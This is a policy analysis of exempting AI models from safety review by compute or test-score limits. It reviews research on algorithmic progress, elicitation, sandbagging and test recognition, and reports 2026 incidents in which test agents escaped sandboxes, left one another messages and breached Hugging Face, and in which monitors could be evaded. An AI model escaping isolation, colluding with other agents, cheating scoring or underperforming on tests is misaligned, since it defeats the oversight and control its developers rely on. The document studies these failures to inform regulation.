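The order would work badly as a deployment envelope. It covers only hacking, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology could be below the threshold. It also has no rule for retesting a model after a customer gives it new tools. A small developer can't check the limit itself, though it can ask whether its model is covered. If the model isn't covered, the developer still doesn't know how far below the threshold it scored, so it can't tell how much more capable its next model can be without being covered.

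Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. A regulator could keep that advantage and be more helpful by publishing the threshold in plain terms, such as the kind of attack a model must be unable to complete, and keeping the individual test problems secret.

### The provisions compared

The EU's two compute limits are the easiest to check, but they apply regardless of the deployment setting. SB 1047's exemption depended much more on judgment, and it was the only one that required a developer to show that its model would be harmless even after someone modified it.

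| Provision | Limit | Duty lifted | Who decides | What ends the exemption | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft (never law) | No hazardous capability, with a margin and allowance for modifications | Testing protocol, safeguards, shutdown capability, yearly certificate | The developer, under penalty of perjury | A reported error, or a finding that the claim was unreasonable | Public test; certificate goes to the regulator |
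| EU compute limit | 10²⁵ operations | Assessment and reduction of systemic risk | The compute figure, plus the Commission's judgment of capabilities | More compute, or capabilities that match the most advanced models | Public |
| EU "similarly safe or safer" models | Comparable to a model already shown to comply | Outside evaluation, published summary, some report updates | The developer, who must demonstrate it | The model is no longer similarly safe | Public criteria; summaries of exempt models may stay private |
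| EU rule on modified models | One third of the original training compute | A provider's duties | The modifying company, from its compute figures | More compute than the limit | Public |
| Executive Order 14409 | Score in a classified hacking assessment | None that is compulsory | The director of the NSA | None stated | Classified tests; no duty to publish the threshold |

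## Measurements of whether compute and test scores bound what a model can do

A compute limit or a maximum test score can exempt a model from further safety analysis only if it reliably caps what the model can do. Researchers have measured how quickly developers learn to do more with the same compute, and how far extra effort raises a model's score. The results are evidence against compute limits that stay fixed for years and score limits that don't specify how to run the test.

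### How fast the required compute falls

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Part of that gain comes from better training data. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, it would take about 3 × 10²⁵ next year at the low rate and under 2 × 10²⁴ at the high rate.

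The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper uses a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, and assumes that research multiplies the effective amount of both by a constant factor every year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the estimate uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and puts the halving time of the compute requirement at 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year.

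The method assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Anson Ho, who worked on the paper, calls this assumption clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends. He also mentions a critic who argues that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. On the other hand, the estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

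Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and fitted

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k within families of models that shared a training method, so that only compute varied. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute requirement therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

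That figure depends heavily on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Two generations give rates of four and five times a year, but the third gives 20. The range across all three generations is from no progress to fiftyfold.

The high figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year by the median of these lines and about 60-fold by a weighted average.

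The individual lines range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which casts doubt on the method. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic blamed two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author reran the analysis without them, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimates progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

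The post also compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so running it uses some of the compute saved in training.

Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure how quickly the best developers' methods improve, and others measure how quickly other developers catch up with an existing capability. Catching up is probably faster, because a developer can train on a stronger model's outputs. An envelope needs the catch-up rate because its compute limit is based on a model already known to be hazardous, and someone may match that model with less compute.

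The agreement on a low rate is also weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all give three or four times a year, but one of them derives its figure from the price of running models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, but attributes it to a 2024 study, so the range may not reflect recent gains from post-training. Ho's best guess for all training is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and 50. I would use ten for planning and check what happens at 50.

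### Whether small training runs gain as much

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known improvements. The improvements they tested increased training efficiency by a total factor of less than 10, and they estimated that all other improvements added less than another factor of 10. An earlier estimate put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

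Their explanation is that some improvements help more as training runs grow. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. They attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and to a better balance between model size and data.

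A very low compute limit may therefore last longer than a high one. But this is a big extrapolation, from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ operations to conclusions about 10²³. Small models also gain a lot from distillation, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. An envelope should either count the compute of the model that supplied the training data or exclude models distilled from a hazardous one.

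In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues give the best evidence that compute does limit capability. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that only the strongest models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted curves of this score against compute to older models, then checked them against newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve was within 2% of what they expected. In mathematics, the attainable score for a given level of compute kept rising.

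This is hard to reconcile with tenfold progress, which should have moved all the curves. Progress may be concentrated in certain skills. If so, an envelope could set a compute limit for each hazard and review the fast-moving hazards more often. However, a few models can still score above a curve of this kind, and an attacker can choose one of them.

### Stronger models trained with less compute

Developers also differ in compute efficiency at the same date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given capability varies by a factor of up to 61 between developers, while improvements they all shared reduced it by a factor of 7.5 over the period studied. A compute limit based on an average developer could therefore be far too high for an efficient one. The paper mainly covers models that don't reason at length.

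Epoch AI publishes compute estimates alongside its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

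Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained with about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scores 22 points higher. It scores about the same as Grok 4, which was trained with 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even if they were off by a factor of ten, compute and capability would not be closely linked. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are both below the EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations.

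According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year of normal progress at the frontier. A rule that required a new analysis only when compute increased would not have required one for GPT-5.

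### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In hacking, it found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested hacking, giving models 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The lag was longer on the simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI says its tests probably slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune its methods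 to them.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a closed model from December 2025, and in hacking to one from February 2026. Open models may lag further behind closed ones in general use, since *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks.

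For an envelope, the lag is roughly how long regulators have between the first closed model with a dangerous skill and a public model with the same skill and no safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that one such public model, the open-weight GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

### How long a fixed compute limit lasts

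These rates determine how long the margin in a compute limit lasts. If the smallest known hazardous model took *M* times as much compute as the limit allows, after accounting for later enhancements, and the compute required falls by a factor of *a* each year, the margin is gone after log *M* / log *a* years.

| Yearly fall in the compute requirement | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
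|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

Individual models can use up a margin even faster. Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. If GPT-5 had been the smallest known hazardous model, a tenfold compute margin would have been nearly gone by then.

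A compute limit with a tenfold margin should probably expire after six months unless someone renews it. A regulator could publish the renewal dates in advance, since developers might find the expiry inconvenient. Eventually the limit could become too low to be useful. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

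### How much effort changes a score

Test scores avoid some of these problems because they measure the finished model, but they depend on how hard the testers try. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An envelope with a limit of 30% would have exempted the model from further safety analysis based on its first score.

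Longer reasoning has a smaller but still substantial effect. A commenter on MIRI's post notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on an index of ten benchmarks when it reasons before answering, and 41 when it doesn't. A developer could honestly report either number as the model's score.

What an attacker can do with a model also depends on the attacker's budget. In one of AISI's tests, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt that uses the full allowance of 100 million tokens costs about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.6, but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. A limit based on a single attempt wouldn't account for this, so a limit on scores should state how many attempts and tokens the testers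 must allow.

Refusals can also lower a model's scores. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused the institute's hacking tasks, and the testers got around this by asking again. If they had counted the refusals as failures, the model would have looked less capable than it was.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored below 1%. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

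The 62.7% score came from the foundation's standard set-up, which treats all developers' models alike. The 99.9% score came from a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps available while it works. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, which is sensible because the comparison would otherwise partly measure the software around each model. The relevant figure for an envelope is 99.9%, because it is closer to what a customer with the same features could get from the model. A limit of 70% would have exempted GPT-6 Astra from further safety analysis under the standard set-up but not under the one with OpenAI's features.

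The scoring rule can matter just as much, as METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR measures a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust, and had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

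If the purpose is to exempt a model from safety analysis, I think the scorer should use the highest estimate and examine the cheating separately. Otherwise, an envelope with a maximum horizon of 24 hours would admit this model on the lowest of three estimates that differ by a factor of at least 24. There is a good case for counting cheating as failure, since the model didn't do the task, but exploiting a flaw in the scoring software shows a skill that a hacker could use.

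### Hidden abilities and recognised tests

A model might also score low because it is hiding what it can do. Researchers at the AI Security Institute and elsewhere studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. Changing the prompts did not reliably recover the hidden abilities, but further training did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task.

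The training also improved some models that weren't hiding any ability, so a rise in the score doesn't prove that a model was underperforming. This makes dishonest models harder to detect, but it matters much less for an envelope. If a little training produces a dangerous skill, an attacker who can train the model can get that skill whether or not the model had it before.

This kind of training can't uncover everything a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it needs examples of the skill, and nobody can supply examples of attacks that humans haven't invented. A model that learned to underperform on its own might also resist the training better than one that researchers taught to underperform.

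A model that hides an ability only during tests has to recognise when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may be better at this.

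Many models probably try just as hard when they recognise a test. But a model that deliberately underperforms on tests could score below a limit that its ability exceeds, even if it doesn't recognise every test. For example, if a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking problems, but recognises 80% of them as tests and deliberately solves only 20% of those, it would score 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%, which is under a limit of 30%.

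### Whether failed tests can establish an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, argue that tests can't show what a model is unable to do. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with stronger elicitation, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have found the best method. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task may also learn what it lacks from information in its prompt. Tests can only show that a model has an ability, which they do when it completes a task.

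They make an exception for misuse of existing models, where testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help from a model. The authors think this is possible in principle but that current testing falls short of it. Beating human attackers is not enough if an AI system acts against its developers' wishes by itself, because the system might use its abilities better than any tester has.

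The argument is right that no number of failed attempts can prove a model will never succeed. Testing also can't prove that a chemical will never cause harm or that an aircraft part will never fail, but regulators approve both when the remaining risk is small enough. Doing the same for AI models depends on whether developers can leave enough margin for abilities that the tests missed.

A developer could allow for such improvements with a safety margin. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% gives some idea of the size required. Ho and colleagues assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. On such a curve, that jump represents about the same gain in capability as one from 2% to 50%. A developer would therefore need a first score of about 2% to be confident that a model would stay below 50% after a similar improvement. At that level, a benchmark can hardly distinguish one weak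 model from another.

An easier test gives a more useful margin. If hazardous models pass it 99% of the time and the envelope's limit is 50%, the distance between those two scores on the same curve is greater than the whole improvement in GPT-4 Turbo. However, the envelope would exempt fewer models, and some harmless models that are good at easy tasks would fall outside it.

Testing for prerequisite skills is similar. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include large AI developers, recommends identifying the skills that novices would need to cause severe harm but currently lack. If novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skills, testers can check whether the model helps them carry out laboratory procedures. If it doesn't, that obstacle remains even after the model is widely available.

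Barnett and Thiergart object that warning signs may appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, or not at all. This is a strong objection to using today's tests to forecast the next model, but a much weaker one to testing whether the present model has a skill that the harm requires. The remaining weakness of such a test is that an attacker may already have the skill the model lacks, or hire someone who does. A model that is useless in the laboratory could still help a trained biologist with planning, so an envelope needs to state which attackers it assumes.

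Developers can also train a model for dangerous tasks before they publish its weights. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which it trained further on biology with web browsing and on hacking exercises. It reported that the resulting model was weaker overall than its closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's High threshold in both areas. A test like this is much better evidence than a low score on the original model, because it includes some of the work an attacker would do.

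But once the weights are public, attackers have years to find something OpenAI missed, and they can use training methods that didn't exist in 2025. If post-training keeps improving quickly, a result from August 2025 becomes a less reliable guide each month to what somebody could do with the same weights.

I think Barnett and Thiergart's argument rules out score limits close to the level at which models become dangerous, and any limit for models that might deliberately deceive their testers. It does not rule out an envelope for much weaker models that fail easy tests even after serious training, but that envelope would be smaller than many developers want.

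### Whether general benchmarks predict dangerous skills

General benchmarks would be a convenient replacement for tests of dangerous skills, which are expensive and sometimes secret. The Frontier Model Forum says that a model behind the frontier can usually be shown to be below a capability threshold by comparing it with a model that has already been evaluated. It prefers benchmarks that correlate strongly with wider abilities, but warns that models with similar general scores can differ in narrow areas relevant to harm.

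The best evidence comes from predicting METR's time horizons, which measure general ability to complete long tasks and so measure danger only indirectly. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Their combined capability score predicted 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while a single benchmark of difficult science questions predicted 75%. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%, and two predicted worse than guessing the average. An envelope should therefore use a combined score rather than a single benchmark.

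Even at 85%, predictions for individual models can be far off. If a typical model's horizon differs from the average by a factor of five, the typical prediction error is a factor of about 1.9. A model with a predicted horizon of one hour could quite easily have a horizon of two hours, and occasionally three and a half. Prediction is also harder near a limit than these percentages suggest, because they come from models ranging from very weak to very strong, while an envelope has to separate models that are fairly similar.

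Developers also specialise. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. The general index therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order for a skill closely related to hacking. The difference is small because both companies train broad models. A company that trained a small model almost entirely on software vulnerabilities, or on virus genomes, could produce a much larger difference.

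The two measurements of open-weight models differ on whether general scores overstate or understate hacking ability. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models lag closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability, so the general index would make them look more dangerous than they are. CAISI finds the opposite for GLM-5.2, whose hacking skills match those of a closed model two months newer than the one it matches in general ability. A general benchmark can still identify very weak models with little effort, but an envelope should add at least one direct test for each hazard.

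## Incidents that tested limits on deployment settings

An envelope has to describe where a model runs as well as its compute and test scores. A developer might want to exempt a system that runs in a closed setting, meaning on isolated machines, without internet access, or only in tests. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models had reached outside systems from settings like these. The best documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills.

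### The closed setting in the Hugging Face attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether agents can exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. It had also left off the safeguards it uses in its products, so that it could measure everything the models could do.

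The isolation was incomplete because the sandboxes could reach a shared internal service for installing software. Agents found ways to use that service's internet connection, and they also used the service to leave one another messages. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and 700 that joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how ExploitGym scored its answers.

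OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. The company already had a second line of defence, monitors that read models' written reasoning, and ran them on many of its training runs but not on these evaluations. An envelope that exempted isolated systems would rely on isolation in the same way, although neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues state that the company skipped a safety analysis because it considered the setting closed.

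The case is also evidence against treating "internal tests only" as a safe category. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is OpenAI's own estimate, but a model is plausibly more dangerous in a test that removes its safeguards and asks it to hack than in an ordinary product.

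Wijk and colleagues, two from the AI safety organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment for the assessment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and they looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not investigate the earlier problems in training or OpenAI's planned fixes, so the evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI.

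### Ten weeks of warning signs

OpenAI's technical report gives the dates on which the closed setting failed and on which somebody noticed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access; at about this time an internal team sees both the messages and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
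| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents had taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems begins |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

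The setting had therefore been open, at least at times, for eight weeks before OpenAI understood the consequences. OpenAI did not notice the attack for days, and the alert came eight days after the attack began. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

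Some employees saw the messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. An exit condition such as "the exemption ends if an agent reaches the internet" would have been met on 26 May, but it would have had no effect unless the team that saw this happen had been required to tell someone with the authority to stop the tests.

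The repair in early July was too narrow. Staff blocked the weaknesses they knew of, removed a shared password and resumed testing within two days. The agents got out by another route the next day. A breach should suspend an exemption until somebody has analysed the whole setting again, since other weaknesses may remain.

In a comment on OpenAI's later safety guidelines, the blogger thezvi would count an attempted breach as an incident even if it fails. OpenAI's records contain such an attempt on 8 May, when an agent tried to get online to complete a spreadsheet whose source files it couldn't open. Counting attempts would produce many more false alarms, but it could have given OpenAI about two months' warning of the attack.

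OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because the company has improved its monitoring since the attack, knowing how the attack worked. The alert in June reached staff, but they let the test continue.

### Copies, contact and effort

A description of the setting that listed only tools and permissions would have missed much of what went wrong, because the number of agents also mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never used the message board. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start such a board (an invented figure). The chance that at least one agent does so is about 0.1% with ten agents and about 86% with 20,000. Once the board exists, agents that would never have started one can join it.

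Contact also made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online and posted them for others to use. Another coordinated hundreds of agents and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Testing a single agent therefore underestimates what many agents can do when they can communicate.

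Agents could affect each other even when they ran at different times. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. A ban on multi-agent tools wouldn't have been enough, because the agents made their own. An envelope should therefore limit the number of copies, rule out contact through anything they share, and require the developer to clear shared storage between runs.

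Impossible tasks and long runs contributed too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer, in some cases far longer than its products allow. An envelope could limit the length of each run quite easily. It is harder to make sure that an agent can stop safely when its task turns out to be impossible, although OpenAI is now training its models to do that.

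### The September training run

After July, OpenAI cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training and built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of the web on which they could still learn to browse. On 20 September a model in training got out of this environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot, although the environment was supposed to be secured and have no internet access.

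OpenAI had wrongly assumed that its network was configured as intended. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* describes the access as brief and limited. The published accounts don't state how long it took anyone to notice, or whether OpenAI had skipped any analysis because it believed the model was offline. OpenAI responded much more strongly than in early July, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

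This setting failed within about two months of a major effort to secure it. At the start of September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and the new escape supports that. OpenAI's technical report had warned that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". Environments change quickly, and several harmless-looking changes can together open a gap.

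If each week's changes have a 1% chance of opening a gap, the chance of at least one gap in a year is about 41%. A yearly check would leave a gap open for six months on average, while a working daily check would leave it open for half a day. A car's sensors can sometimes detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for. An envelope that relies on isolation needs something similar, such as an automatic test that repeatedly tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and stops the system if it connects.

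### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests, the earliest in April. The tests were misconfigured, so the models were not running in the setting Anthropic had intended. The first test took place up to about four months before the disclosure, but we can't tell from this when Anthropic noticed. IANS adds that Claude's unintended actions affected some US government websites and prompted a White House directive to AI companies to secure their systems.

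Much less is public about the other companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta, like Anthropic, revealed cases in which its models accessed real organisations during evaluations. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) names Google among the affected companies. Neither article explains what setting each company had assumed, how long the problem lasted or whether anyone had skipped an analysis. These cases are evidence that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI, but they don't help decide which conditions an envelope should contain.

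### Whether the new controls work

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that could access the internet. It then examined each workload separately before letting it resume. This is close to the opposite of an envelope, which would clear all workloads of a given type at once.

OpenAI announced its policy on offline training on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now work with a stored version of the web. They still have browsers and coding tools, but may communicate only with approved agents. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, presents the policy as a response to the series of incidents. The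 policy is to stay in place until safeguards improve enough to justify wider access, a condition that an outsider could not measure.

OpenAI still kept a few connections for recording performance, logging and authentication. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these connected services, as well as ways to escape from virtual machines and to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had separated. OpenAI then fixed flaws, restricted its network further and resumed training on 1 October.

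In its summary of this exercise, OpenAI claims only that the agents found no way to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This is much weaker than claiming that they found no route at all, since there may have been routes that were difficult to use or that would have set off an alarm. The isolation therefore depends on how well the monitors work and how well people respond to them.

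Outsiders have found weaknesses in those monitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified this. They published only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and OpenAI could redact it without letting them disclose the redactions.

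There is some evidence that newer monitoring works better. In a post about models that work on long tasks, OpenAI describes replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model connected to other running machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to connect to some of other employees' machines. That may well have been harmless, but agents in the Hugging Face attack also began by exploring what they could reach.

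IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November post on managing risk, reports that the company's new "control room" can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But a problem has to be detected before that order is given, and OpenAI's target for alerts is 30 minutes, about 50 times as long, so faster detection would now help more than a faster shutdown.

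OpenAI published that post only seven weeks after training resumed. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, it would be weak evidence, because the agents in the first incident had internet access for eight weeks before OpenAI linked them to the attack.

Outside assessors may provide better evidence. In November OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access is very narrow. Only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that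 assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

This objection seems important given what happened in May, when one team had seen something and the people in charge hadn't heard about it. An assessor with every log file could miss that, but might learn it in an afternoon of talking to employees. According to The Decoder, METR itself lists staff interviews, complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved among the requirements for a thorough incident investigation.

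### Weaker models in narrow settings

The detailed accounts all concern some of the strongest existing models, and the Hugging Face attack happened in a test that asked models to hack. An envelope would mostly exempt much weaker systems, such as the parcel assistant described earlier, and no developer appears to have published incident data on such systems. The attack is therefore not good evidence that a weak model with one database lookup is likely to escape.

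The lack of reports also isn't reassuring, because developers look hardest at their strongest models. OpenAI's August monitoring rule, for example, doesn't cover models weaker than Sol. If a weaker model did something unauthorised in an unmonitored run, the company would be less likely to find out.

The available incident counts don't help much, because nobody has published the number of uneventful runs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The rate for those 80 incidents would be 1% if there were 8,000 runs, or one in a million if there were 80 million. An envelope would also need separate figures for each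 type of model and setting, since an average could hide a dangerous combination.

To escape from the sandbox during the attack, agents had to find unknown software flaws, which a weak model probably can't do. The first message board required no flaw, because OpenAI had allowed the agents to write to the shared service. In May an agent also used a Hugging Face credential that someone had left exposed on the public web. These last two steps were fairly simple, so a much weaker model might manage them if it had the same permissions.

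For weak models, the most important conditions are probably ordinary permissions and correct configuration. The parcel assistant can only read its database, so its copies can't leave one another messages there. If the retailer lets the assistant add notes to customers' accounts, and other copies read those notes, the copies are in contact even though nobody has connected them. That should count as a change of setting under the envelope, although the developer might need only a short analysis to clear it.

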